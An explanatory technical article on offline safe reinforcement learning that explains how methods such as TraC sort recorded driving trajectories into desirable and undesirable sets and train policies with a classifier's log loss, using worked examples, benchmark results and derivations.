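# Learning policies from desirable and undesirable trajectories: classifier scores and their relation to human-feedback learning

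## The problem and the basic concepts

Learning from desirable and undesirable trajectories is a way of training a decision-making program, such as a driving controller, from records of past behaviour. A person or a rule sorts the recorded episodes into good and bad. A classifier then scores each episode, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. The approach belongs to offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to learn good sequences of decisions from a fixed dataset, without trying out new actions.

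Suppose a company has a log of a thousand drives along one stretch of road. In some, the car arrives quickly without hitting anything. In others, it drives slowly, or arrives quickly but hits two vehicles on the way. The company wants a controller that drives fast and avoids collisions, but it cannot let a half-trained controller practise in traffic, so the controller has to learn from the log alone. The log records each drive's progress and collisions, but nobody has labelled the individual decisions as right or wrong.

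At every moment the car is in a *state* (its position and speed, the vehicles around it) and takes an *action* (steering, throttle, brake). A *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The recorded sequence of states and actions of one episode is a *trajectory*, written $\tau$. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the subject, write the probability that a policy produces a given trajectory as a product:

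$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\, T(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)$$

Here $d_0$ is the probability of the starting state, and $T$ is the probability of moving from one state to the next after an action. Training can change only the factors $\pi(a_t|s_t)$, so it makes a whole drive more or less likely by making the actions along it more or less likely.

Each step also brings a reward, such as the metres gained, and the sum over the episode is the *return*, $R(\tau)$. Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. A step that breaks a safety rule incurs a *cost*, and the total over the episode is $C(\tau)$. An episode counts as safe if its total cost is no higher than the *cost budget*, $\kappa$. Researchers often divide the total cost by the budget, so a normalized cost of 1 means the episode used exactly its budget.

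Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assembled 38 recorded datasets of this kind, known as DSRL, which much of the later work uses for testing. Nine come from a driving simulator, with three types of road and three densities of traffic. Liu and colleagues plot each trajectory as a point, with total cost on the horizontal axis and total reward on the vertical axis. The budget is a vertical line on this plot. The troublesome points are high up and to the right of the line, because these trajectories earn high rewards but exceed the budget and should not be imitated.

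### Copying the log, and where that fails

The simplest way to learn from a log is *behaviour cloning*, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the driver's recorded action in each state. Cloning the whole log copies the collisions too. Cloning only the safe drives avoids that, but it also copies any excessive caution in those drives and discards the examples of what not to do. On the benchmark's medium road with average traffic, Liu and colleagues found that a clone of all the data reached a normalized reward of 0.77 (where 1 is the best return on record for the task) at 2.53 times the budget, while a clone of the safe drives stayed at 0.21 times the budget but reached only 0.31.

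A cloned policy also makes small errors, which can compound. A car that drifts half a metre towards the verge may reach a state that the recorded drivers never entered. The data then contains no example of how to recover, so the policy's next action is closer to a guess and may take the car further off course. This mismatch between the states in the data and the states that the trained policy visits is called *distribution shift*.

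*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) illustrates the damage with a simple learner that has a fixed chance of error at each step and stays lost after its first error. If that chance is one in a thousand, the learner spends an average of about 5 steps lost in an episode of 100 steps and about 19 in an episode of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of lost steps. Levine and colleagues give the corresponding worst-case bound, in which the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the episode length. The growth drops to linear if an expert can supply the right action in the states that the learner itself reaches, but that requires new driving, which the company in the example has ruled out.

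The quadratic law does not always hold. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss (explained below). They found that the clone's shortfall against a deterministic expert grows linearly with episode length, provided that the clone uses the same network at every time step and that network can in principle represent the expert. If the total reward of an episode stays within a fixed range regardless of its length, the shortfall does not depend on length. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow as episodes got longer. For experts who act partly at random, it can still grow quadratically.

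This is good news for people who have a log of expert driving and want a policy that drives the same way. It is less reassuring for the company in the example, because its log is a mixture, and a policy that drives better than the mixture has to depart from the data by design. According to Levine and colleagues, the core difficulty is that the learner must predict what would happen under courses of action that the data do not show, and a model trained on one distribution of states is not guaranteed to perform well on another.

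### The constrained problem

Researchers usually state the company's wish as an optimization with two conditions attached:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa \quad \text{and} \quad D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon$$

The policy should maximise expected return while keeping expected cost within the budget and staying near the data. Here $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy, the mixture of drivers that produced the log, and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance from it that the designer will tolerate. The formulation is still current, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives almost the same one for methods that limit expected cost. Because the budget applies to the average, a policy that incurs a cost of 18 in half its drives and nothing in the rest satisfies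 a budget of 10, even though half its drives exceed it.

The usual choice for $D$ is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a single state it is

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}$$

If recorded drivers approaching an amber light braked half the time and drove on half the time, a policy that does the same has a divergence of 0. A policy that brakes with probability 0.8 has a divergence of $0.8 \log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 \log(0.2/0.5)$, or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. If the policy gives any probability to an action that no recorded driver would take, the divergence is infinite. Capping the divergence therefore restricts the policy to actions for which the log has some evidence.

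The common way to handle the cost condition is to turn it into a price. A number $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, sets how much return a unit of excess cost is worth, and the problem becomes

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \ \max_\pi \ J_r(\pi) - \lambda \, (J_c(\pi) - \kappa)$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected return and the expected cost. Training alternates between the two players of this small game. The policy takes a step towards a higher value of the whole expression; then $\lambda$ goes up if the cost is over budget and down if it is under. The trouble lies in the delay. While the price is still too low, the policy drives recklessly. By the time the price has caught up it may have overshot, and the best reply to a very high price on collisions is a car that hardly moves.

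Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, attribute many of the problems in earlier methods to this min-max training. They argue that it is unstable because it pursues reward and enforces safety in a single process, and they propose sorting and scoring whole trajectories instead. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly lists slow progress, sensitivity to the relative step sizes of policy and multiplier, and oscillation near the edge of the budget. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the instability a broadly recognized problem even with a single multiplier.

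Gong and colleagues also object that most existing methods turn the overall cost budget into a constraint at each time step, which loses information about the sequence as a whole. They give no worked example, but two simple cases show how such a constraint can fail when the budget for a drive is 10. If the rule at each step is that future cost must stay below 10, a car that has already incurred 8 and will incur 6 more passes the test but finishes at 14. If the budget is instead divided evenly over 200 steps, each step is allowed 0.05, so brushing the kerb once, at a cost of 1, breaks the rule even though the drive's total is 9 under budget. Gong and colleagues report both kinds of failure, unsafe policies and over-cautious policies with low rewards.

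It is harder to tell how much step-by-step costs contribute to these problems. Gong and colleagues compare their method with complete algorithms that differ from it in many ways, and none of their experiments changes only the level at which the cost applies. Liu and colleagues had already offered another explanation for the same problems. An offline learner cannot measure the cost of its current policy directly, so it has to estimate that cost from the log. The penalty nearly disappears and the policy takes risks if the estimate is too low, while the policy becomes too cautious if the estimate is too high. A small bias of this sort does little harm in ordinary offline learning, but with a hard threshold it can determine whether the policy counts as safe.

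Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the min-max game between policy and multiplier, although they agree that the usual training either oscillates or ends in policies with almost no reward. They restrict $\lambda$ to a handful of fixed values and choose among them with a bandit algorithm, a standard procedure for picking repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs. This also removes the need for separate estimates of the policy's value. Two values were enough for strong results on DSRL tasks with tight budgets, and more than five added little. The instability therefore seems to come at least partly from how people have solved the min-max problem. This weakens the case that the min-max form must be abandoned, though a simpler method would still be welcome.

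### Scoring whole trajectories

The simpler route is classification. A *binary classifier* is a model that takes an input and gives the probability that it belongs to one of two classes. Here the input is a trajectory and the classes are desirable and undesirable. The model first computes a *desirability score* $z$, which can be any real number, and the *sigmoid* function turns it into a probability:

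$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, large positive scores give probabilities close to 1, and large negative scores give probabilities close to 0. Training the classifier requires a measure of its error. The standard measure is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the true label.

Two drives go through the amber light, one cleanly and one ending in a collision. The clean drive has a score of 2, which gives it a 0.88 probability of being desirable. It is desirable, so its loss is $-\log 0.88$, about 0.13. The collision has a score of −1, which gives it a 0.27 probability of being desirable and a 0.73 probability of being undesirable. It is undesirable, so its loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If the collision had also scored 2, its loss would have been 2.13, about seventeen times that of the clean drive.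 Confident errors like this produce large losses and have the most influence on training. At a score of −5, the collision's loss would be less than 0.01, and lowering the score further would barely reduce it.

Behaviour cloning commonly uses the same loss, with the recorded action as the label. If a driver braked at the light and the policy gave braking a probability of 0.8, the loss for that step is $-\log 0.8$, or about 0.22.

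The method has three steps. First, Gong and colleagues divide the log into two sets. Every trajectory that exceeds the cost budget goes into the undesirable set. Safe trajectories with high returns go into the desirable set, and safe ones with low returns may also go into the undesirable set. This is stricter than the constrained problem in one way, because each drive is judged by itself and a low-cost drive can't make up for one that exceeds the budget. Second, they score each trajectory. Third, they change the policy so that the behaviour behind high scores becomes more probable and the behaviour behind low scores becomes less probable.

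The score can be computed from the policy itself, as in TraC, the method of Gong and colleagues. This approach compares the probability that the policy gives to each recorded action with the probability under a fixed *reference policy*, usually a policy cloned from all the data, and adds up the differences along the trajectory. The classifier then has no parameters of its own, so its log loss can only be lowered by changing the policy. The same update trains both the classifier and the policy, and there is no multiplier to tune.

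Alternatively, a separate classifier can do the scoring, trained only to tell desirable from undesirable behaviour. Its scores affect the policy indirectly, either by selecting or weighting the data that the policy clones or by serving as a reward or cost in ordinary reinforcement learning. *OSIL* (2026), for instance, infers costs from trajectories labelled "non-preferred" and trains the policy to avoid those costs while staying close to the data. The classifier adds a risk because it too is trained only on the log and may misjudge behaviour that the log does not contain.

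In the driving example, a rule can sort the trajectories because the log records the costs. Often no such record exists, and people have to judge. They can compare two trajectories, or two answers from a chatbot, and say which is better. This is a *pairwise preference*, and developers often fit a reward model to many such comparisons. People can also judge a single item as good or bad, which is a *binary label*. A comparison does not show whether either item is acceptable, since both drives may have ended in a crash. A binary label does show this, but it does not rank the items within each group. Desirable and undesirable sets have the form of binary labels, whereas the score that Gong and colleagues use comes from a model of how people make comparisons.

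## Dividing trajectories into desirable and undesirable sets

The classifier learns whatever distinction separates the two sets, so the sorting rule determines which behaviour the policy will copy and which it will avoid. TraC's rule needs only the total cost and the return of each trajectory:

1. Split the log into safe and unsafe trajectories by total cost.
2. Rank the safe trajectories by return.
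3. Put the top x% of the safe trajectories into the desirable set.
4. Put the bottom y% of the safe trajectories into the undesirable set, together with every unsafe trajectory.
5. Drop the safe trajectories in between.

Gong and colleagues then give each trajectory a weight $w$, which multiplies its contribution to the classifier's loss. The weight depends on where the return lies between the lowest and the highest return in the log:

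$$u(\tau) = \frac{R(\tau) - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

A desirable trajectory gets the weight $w = \delta + (1-\delta)\,u(\tau)$, so trajectories with higher returns count more. A safe trajectory in the undesirable set gets $w = \delta + (1-\delta)\,(1-u(\tau))$, so those with lower returns count more. Both weights lie between $\delta$ and 1. Every unsafe trajectory gets a weight of 1, because the policy should avoid it regardless of its return.

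The table applies the rule to six invented drives with a budget of 10 and $\delta = 0.5$. The last three columns use the three combinations of x and y that Gong and colleagues chose for their experiments.

| Drive | Return | Cost | x = 50, y = 0 | x = 50, y = 50 | x = 25, y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 4 | desirable, 0.9 | desirable, 0.9 | desirable, 0.9 |
| B | 70 | 9 | desirable, 0.8 | desirable, 0.8 | dropped |
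| C | 50 | 0 | dropped | undesirable, 0.8 | dropped |
| D | 30 | 2 | dropped | undesirable, 0.9 | dropped |
| E | 110 | 25 | undesirable, 1 | undesirable, 1 | undesirable, 1 |
| F | 10 | 14 | undesirable, 1 | undesirable, 1 | undesirable, 1 |

Returns run from 10 to 110, so drive A lies 80% of the way up and its weight is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. A is the best safe drive, but its weight is below 1 because $R_{\max}$ comes from the whole log and the unsafe drive E earned more. Drive C incurred no cost, but it was slow, so with y at 50 the policy learns to avoid it.

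The value of $\delta$ seems to matter little. Gong and colleagues give it as 0.5 in their description of the method and 0.7 in their list of settings. On two of the three tasks where they varied it, reward changed by at most 0.06. On the third, a driving task with a medium road and average traffic, reward was 0.74 at $\delta = 0.7$ and 0.65 at $\delta = 1$, where all weights are equal.

### The balance between the sets

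The two sets usually differ in size, so Gong and colleagues add a weight for each set, $\lambda_d$ for desirable and $\lambda_u$ for undesirable trajectories. The two sum to 1, and a preset number $\eta$ fixes their proportion:

$$\lambda_d N_d = \eta\,\lambda_u N_u$$

Here $N_d$ is the number of desirable trajectories and $N_u$ is the number of undesirable ones. The last column of the table has one desirable drive and two undesirable ones. With $\eta = 0.25$, this gives $\lambda_d = 1/3$ and $\lambda_u = 2/3$, so the undesirable set as a whole has four times the weight of the desirable one.

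Raising $\eta$ from 0.25 to 2 lowered the reward on the driving task from 0.74 to 0.66. Gong and colleagues attribute the drop to a higher $\eta$ putting less weight on desirable trajectories, but in their formula a higher $\eta$ puts more weight on them, so the cause is unclear.

The cost budget strongly affects the balance between the two sets. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) presents PreSa, a related method that learns from separate labels for safety and preferences for reward. In its data for a simulated rolling ball, 20% of the recorded pieces were safe at a budget of 10 and 40% at a budget of 40. Removing the weights that correct for this imbalance raised average normalized cost over four tasks from 0.29 to 3.72 and lowered average reward from 0.28 to 0.02. Correcting for set size therefore mattered far more in PreSa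 than the fine grading by return did in TraC.

### Choosing x and y

Gong and colleagues set x and y to 50 and 0 for BulletGym, a family of tasks with simulated balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots. They used 50 and 50 for SafetyGym, where most tasks involve reaching a goal among hazards, and 25 and 0 for the driving tasks. The undesirable set therefore included slow but safe trajectories only in SafetyGym, and held only unsafe trajectories in the other two families. On the driving tasks, the classification step did not use three-quarters of the safe trajectories.

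To test these choices, they varied x and y on two tasks. On AntCircle, in which a four-legged robot runs in a circle, raising x lowered cost and left reward about the same. Changing y also had little effect on reward, and cost was lowest at y = 0. On the driving task with a medium road and average traffic, raising either x or y lowered both reward and cost.

The effect of x on the driving task is expected, because a larger share of safe drives includes slower ones for the policy to copy. It is more surprising that the policy earned less reward when it was taught to avoid the slowest safe drives, the set controlled by y, since this should have made it faster. Gong and colleagues conclude that TraC is generally robust to both settings, but two tasks are limited evidence for that.

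They also trained the policy on each set alone, on three tasks. With only desirable trajectories, it earned high rewards at fairly low cost. With only undesirable ones, it earned very little reward and, on AntCircle, also incurred very high costs. Using both sets gave the best results.

*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) uses a small example to show why avoiding bad trajectories is not enough. Three routes have rewards of 2, 3 and 8, and the first exceeds the cost limit. The current policy takes them with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, for an average reward of 5.8. A new policy that takes the second route with probability 4/5 and the third with probability 1/5 avoids the bad route, but its average reward is only 4. If the policy also imitates the two good routes in their recorded proportions, it takes the third with probability 3/4 and its average reward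 is 6.75.

### What dropping the middle loses

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng et al., 2025) objects that methods like TraC often discard large parts of the dataset, and with them much of the variety in safe behaviour. For example, a drive with a middling return may include a well-judged merge or a recovery from a skid that appears in none of the fastest drives.

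Their alternative, B2R, keeps every safe trajectory. It uses a sequence model that predicts each action from the recent past, the remaining return and the remaining cost. At deployment, the user sets the initial value of this cost number to the budget. Few recorded drives have exactly that cost, so the model has few examples that start from that value. Su and colleagues solve this by adding the unused budget, $\kappa - C(\tau)$, to the cost number at every step. For drive A, with a cost of 4 and a budget of 10, the number then starts at 10 instead of 4 and ends at 6 instead of 0. Every safe drive now starts at 10, so the model can learn from all of them how to drive within that budget.

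A simplified driving task that rewards speed but penalises speeds above 10 illustrates the benefit. A model trained only on drives at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit. B2R, which also learned from slower drives, kept its speed a margin below the limit.

The objection has some force, but B2R also loses information, because it discards every unsafe trajectory and so has no examples of what to avoid. The dropped drives still have some influence in TraC, because its reference policy is cloned from the whole log, but TraC does not label them as good or bad. TraC's own tests are inconclusive, since keeping more safe trajectories helped on AntCircle but reduced reward on the driving task. B2R reached safe policies on 35 of the 38 benchmark tasks, but the data it keeps may not be the reason, because its network and training also differ from TraC's.

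### When a return cut-off labels luck

A high return can come from a good decision or from an easy situation. Suppose a driving log contains easy and hard starts, and the driver can choose a better or a worse action in each. All four combinations result in safe drives.

| Start | Action | Return | Label with a median cut | Label within each start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | better | 10 | desirable | desirable |
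| Easy | worse | 8 | desirable | undesirable |
| Hard | better | 6 | undesirable | desirable |
| Hard | worse | 2 | undesirable | undesirable |

The median return is 7, so splitting the drives there makes both easy drives desirable and both hard drives undesirable. Each set contains the better action once and the worse action once. The labels therefore depend only on whether the driver had an easy start and give no information about which action to choose.

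TraC's weights recover part of the lost information. With $\delta = 0.5$, the easy drives get weights of 1 and 0.875, so training favours the better action slightly. The hard drives get 0.75 and 1, so training pushes the better action down less than the worse one. Dropping the middle drives also helps. With x and y both at 25, only the drives with returns of 10 and 2 remain, and their labels match the quality of the action. However, the desirable set then has no example of how to handle a hard start.

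Labels can also favor the worse action if the policy can't tell the two starts apart, for instance because the difficulty lies in traffic further down the road. Suppose the drivers who chose the worse action happened to have easy traffic 90% of the time, and those who chose the better action had hard traffic 90% of the time. The median cut then marks 90% of the drives with the worse action as desirable and only 10% of those with the better action.

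The natural remedy is to rank each drive only against drives with comparable starts, as in the last column of the table. Subtracting the average return for the start from each drive's return is equivalent. The easy drives average 9 and get +1 and −1, while the hard drives average 4 and get +2 and −2. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) makes a similar correction in a classroom study of tutoring software, comparing students' final scores after adjusting for their scores before the lessons.

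Few drives in a driving log have exactly matching starts. Wide groups, such as all drives on wet roads, still mix easy and hard starts, while narrow groups may contain too few drives to rank. A model could instead predict the expected return from each start, but TraC doesn't otherwise need this estimate. Each driving dataset in the DSRL benchmark already covers a single type of road and density of traffic, so the problem is smaller there than it would be for a company that pooled all its drives.

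Labeling trajectories relative to others in their group doesn't work for cost. If every drive in heavy traffic exceeded the budget, labeling the least costly ones desirable would train the policy to exceed it too. But applying the fixed budget would leave the policy with no desirable examples of driving in heavy traffic, even though some of those drives may have exceeded the budget because another driver swerved.

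Bad luck also limits a theoretical result that supports sorting trajectories by cost. Hoang and colleagues prove that if a policy gives no probability to trajectories above the cost limit and keeps the relative probabilities of the others, its expected cost is within the limit. Such a policy may not exist if, for example, other drivers cause some of the collisions, because no choice of actions can remove exactly those episodes and keep the relative probabilities of the rest.

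Another difficulty is that good and bad episodes alike contain a mix of good and bad decisions. In a dissertation using records from hospitals and tutoring software, Islam found that adding imperfect trajectories improved the learned policy if they were ranked by quality and made it worse if they were not. A later method in the dissertation spreads each trajectory's rank over its individual decisions, using a statistical estimate of how much each decision contributed to the outcome. This method outperformed the version that weighted whole trajectories.

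### Labelling segments

Whole episodes can be very long, so training often uses segments. Gong and colleagues sample segments uniformly and say that shorter ones may also perform better. They used whole trajectories in BulletGym, segments 75% of the trajectory length in SafetyGym, and segments 25% of the length in the driving tasks.

Dividing the data by whole trajectories gives each segment the label of the trajectory it comes from, which can mislabel most of a drive. Suppose a 200-step episode exceeds its budget because of one crash at step 100. Only about a third of the possible 50-step segments contain the crash, and the rest show ordinary driving labeled as undesirable. Over many drives the error partly averages out, since ordinary driving also appears in the desirable set, but it still weakens the contrast between the sets.

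The alternative is to label each segment by its own cost, which requires a segment budget. In PreSa, Gong and colleagues scale the episode budget by segment length. If the budget for a 200-step drive is 10, a 50-step segment may have a cost of at most 2.5. When all four quarters stay within 2.5, the whole drive stays within 10, so a policy that always meets the segment budget also meets the episode budget.

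The reverse does not hold, so the scaled budget is stricter. A drive whose only cost is 4 for brushing a barrier is well within the episode budget of 10, but the quarter containing the contact exceeds its budget of 2.5 and counts as unsafe. Short bursts of cost are common in driving because a collision takes a moment and the rest of the trip incurs no cost. The rule labels more of these bursts unsafe as segments get shorter. With one-step segments, it becomes the evenly divided budget that TraC was meant to avoid.

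In Gong and colleagues' experiments, stricter labels did not lead to safer policies. Across seven BulletGym tasks, the average normalized cost was 1.05 with 32-step segments, 0.91 with 64-step segments and 0.90 with 128-step segments. The pattern varied by task. Longer segments reduced the cost from 0.99 to 0.32 for a drone flying in a circle, but on one running task the longest segments produced the highest cost.

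### A threshold that rises with the policy

All these rules divide a fixed log. When a learner can train in a simulator, it keeps producing new trajectories, and a return that was good early in training may later be poor. Hoang and colleagues designed a rule for this case. A trajectory is good if its return is at least $R_G$ and its cost is within the limit. It is bad if its return is below a lower threshold $R_B$ or its cost exceeds the limit. Safe trajectories with returns between the two thresholds belong to neither set.

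In each round, the current policy generates a batch of trajectories, and the algorithm sets $R_B$ to the batch's mean return minus one standard deviation. If the first batch has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3, the threshold is 5, and a safe trajectory with a return of 6 is not put in the bad set. If a later batch has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 2, the threshold is 9, and a new trajectory with a return of 6 is put in the bad set. A cap keeps $R_B$ well below $R_G$. The algorithm adds new trajectories to the sets from earlier rounds and does not relabel the old ones.

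$R_G$ normally stays fixed at the average return of the starting policy, but this can fail when the starting policy is too weak to produce good trajectories. In a test with six random starting policies, one never reached high rewards. Hoang and colleagues solved this by letting $R_G$ move too, setting it to the batch mean plus two standard deviations. However, the moving threshold gave lower rewards when the learner could reach the fixed one. They also warn against making the sets too strict. Strict sets are better according to their theory, but a policy that produces only the good trajectories may be impossible to find.

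A learner that interacts with its environment can also collect a more useful mix of trajectories to sort, whereas an offline learner has to use the mix in its log. Hoang and colleagues trained their starting policy with a cost limit of 28, rather than the final limit of 18, so that it would produce more trajectories with high rewards and more unsafe ones.

### Missing and wrong labels

The rules so far require a recorded cost. Without one, someone may still be able to identify the trajectories that broke the limit. Hoang and colleagues simulated this on two tasks by telling the learner only whether each trajectory broke the limit, and it still learned safe policies with competitive rewards.

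Even these verdicts often cover only part of the log. A company may have 50 confirmed accidents and 950 drives that nobody has checked. If 95 of the unchecked drives are also bad, treating them all as desirable mislabels 10% of the set. A classifier can still rank behaviour correctly if the confirmed accidents are typical of bad drives. Hoang and colleagues show that, when both sets count equally, the best classifier's odds equal the ratio of a behaviour's frequencies in the two sets. Suppose tailgating is ten times as common in bad drives as in good ones. Its frequency in the unchecked set is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times that in good drives, so the ratio between the two sets is about 5.3 instead of 10. Tailgating still ranks as worse than behaviour with a lower true ratio, though the gap is smaller.

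The ranking is unreliable if the confirmed accidents are unrepresentative. If they are all rear-end collisions, for example, dangerous overtaking may appear only among the unchecked drives and be mistaken for desirable driving. OSIL, which infers its costs from a set of non-preferred trajectories, also depends on how representative that set is.

The most direct recent evidence on wrong labels comes from the PreSa paper. Gong and colleagues flipped a random share of the safety labels on four tasks and measured the normalized cost of the resulting policies:

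| Task | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 1.49 |
| BallCircle | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| DroneRun | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| DroneCircle | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 1.41 |

Policy costs rose steadily on three of the four tasks, and two exceeded the budget at 30%. Rewards on those three tasks also rose slightly, as one would expect if some fast, unsafe behaviour had been labelled safe. When the preferences about reward were flipped instead, no task exceeded its budget even at 30%, but the reward on DroneCircle fell from 0.54 to 0.18. The starting margin also matters. DroneCircle's cost was already 0.72 with clean labels and went over budget at 20%, while BallCircle never came close to exceeding its budget.

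Gong and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that PreSa consistently outperforms the alternatives under noise. One alternative gives a segment a positive label only if it is both safe and preferred to its partner. At 30% noise, that method kept three of the four tasks within budget, while PreSa kept two. The alternative's results are odd, though, since its cost on BallRun fell from 4.79 with clean labels to 0.04 with 10% of them flipped.

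Random label flips are also a mild error, because they affect easy and hard drives alike. A return cut-off that ignores the starting situation makes the same mistake on every hard start, so adding more drives to the log does not correct it.

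## Using the policy itself as the classifier

The obvious way to train on both sets is to raise the probability of the desirable trajectories and lower the probability of the undesirable ones:

$$\max_\theta \ \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}_d} \log p_\theta(\tau) \;-\; \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}_u} \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy network's parameters, and $\mathcal{D}_d$ and $\mathcal{D}_u$ are the desirable and undesirable sets. Only the terms $\log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ depend on $\theta$. Maximising the sum over desirable trajectories is ordinary behaviour cloning, and the sum over undesirable trajectories is the same objective with the sign reversed.

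The gain from the reversed part has no limit, which makes the objective unstable. Raising the probability of a good action from 0.5 to 1 gains 0.69, and the probability can go no higher. Lowering the probability of a bad action from 0.1 to 0.01 gains 2.3, and each further tenfold cut adds another 2.3. Training can therefore keep improving the total by making bad actions that are already rare even rarer, even while good actions lose probability.

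A steering example shows where this leads. Suppose the policy outputs one steering value $m$, and the log-probability of a recorded action is minus its squared distance from $m$. In the same state, a good driver steered at 0.5 and a bad driver at 0.3. The objective is then

$$-(m-0.5)^2 + (m-0.3)^2 = 0.4\,m - 0.16$$

which is a straight line. Beyond 0.5 the policy resembles the good driver less and less, but the growing distance from the bad driver more than makes up for it, so the best steering value is infinite.

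A classifier's log loss avoids this problem because it flattens out once a trajectory is clearly classified correctly. To use this loss, TraC needs a way to turn the policy's action probabilities into a desirability score.

### From advantages to a score

The score comes from a form of reinforcement learning that charges the policy for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In a single state, the policy maximises

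$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left[Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}\right]$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward after action $a$, minus any later charges. The *temperature* $\alpha$ is the price of each unit of KL divergence. To find the best policy, let $Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$ and define

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{Z(s)}$$

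The objective then equals $\alpha \log Z(s) - \alpha D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. A divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$, and its value is $V^*(s) = \alpha \log Z(s)$. The *advantage* $A^*(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V^*(s)$ measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's overall prospect in that state. Substituting it gives

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\, e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha} \qquad\text{or}\qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}$$

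Suppose the reference policy brakes at the amber light half the time, and that braking is worth 1 and driving on is worth 0. With $\alpha = 1$, the best policy brakes with probability 0.73. Its overall prospect is 0.62, so the advantage is 0.38 for braking and −0.62 for driving on. With $\alpha = 0.2$, departing from the reference is penalized less, and the best policy brakes with probability 0.993.

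The advantage is therefore readable from the policy, without a separate model of rewards. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, used this identity to learn from pairwise preferences, mostly in a version without a reference policy. Gong and colleagues use it to classify single trajectories. TraC's score adds up the discounted log ratios along the trajectory, with the policy in training in place of the optimal one:

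$$z_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

This replacement needs justification because the identity holds only for the optimal policy. Hejna and colleagues prove that any function that meets the normalization condition for advantages is the optimal advantage for some reward function. Their proof uses the function itself as the reward and shows that the corresponding policy is already optimal for it. The same argument works with a reference policy. A half-trained policy's score is therefore a true total advantage, but for a reward implied by that policy. Training changes the policy, and with it the implied reward, to give desirable trajectories positive totals and undesirable ones negative totals. The argument does not guarantee that the implied reward matches the one the company had in mind.

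### The loss and its gradient

TraC applies the weighted log loss to these scores. With the trajectory weights $w$ and the set weights from the sorting stage, which sum to 1 and satisfy $\lambda_d N_d = \eta\,\lambda_u N_u$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\lambda_d \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}_d} w(\tau) \log \sigma(z_\theta(\tau)) - \lambda_u \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}_u} w(\tau) \log\big(1-\sigma(z_\theta(\tau))\big)$$

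The slope of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-(1-\sigma(z))$, and the slope of $-\log(1-\sigma(z))$ is $\sigma(z)$. The reference policy is fixed, so the gradient of the score is $\alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$, which is the cloning gradient with a discount. One step of training therefore moves the parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{\tau} c(\tau) \sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

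$$c(\tau) = \begin{cases} \ \ \lambda_d\, w(\tau)\,\big(1-\sigma(z_\theta(\tau))\big) & \text{if } \tau \text{ is desirable} \\ -\lambda_u\, w(\tau)\,\sigma(z_\theta(\tau)) & \text{if } \tau \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

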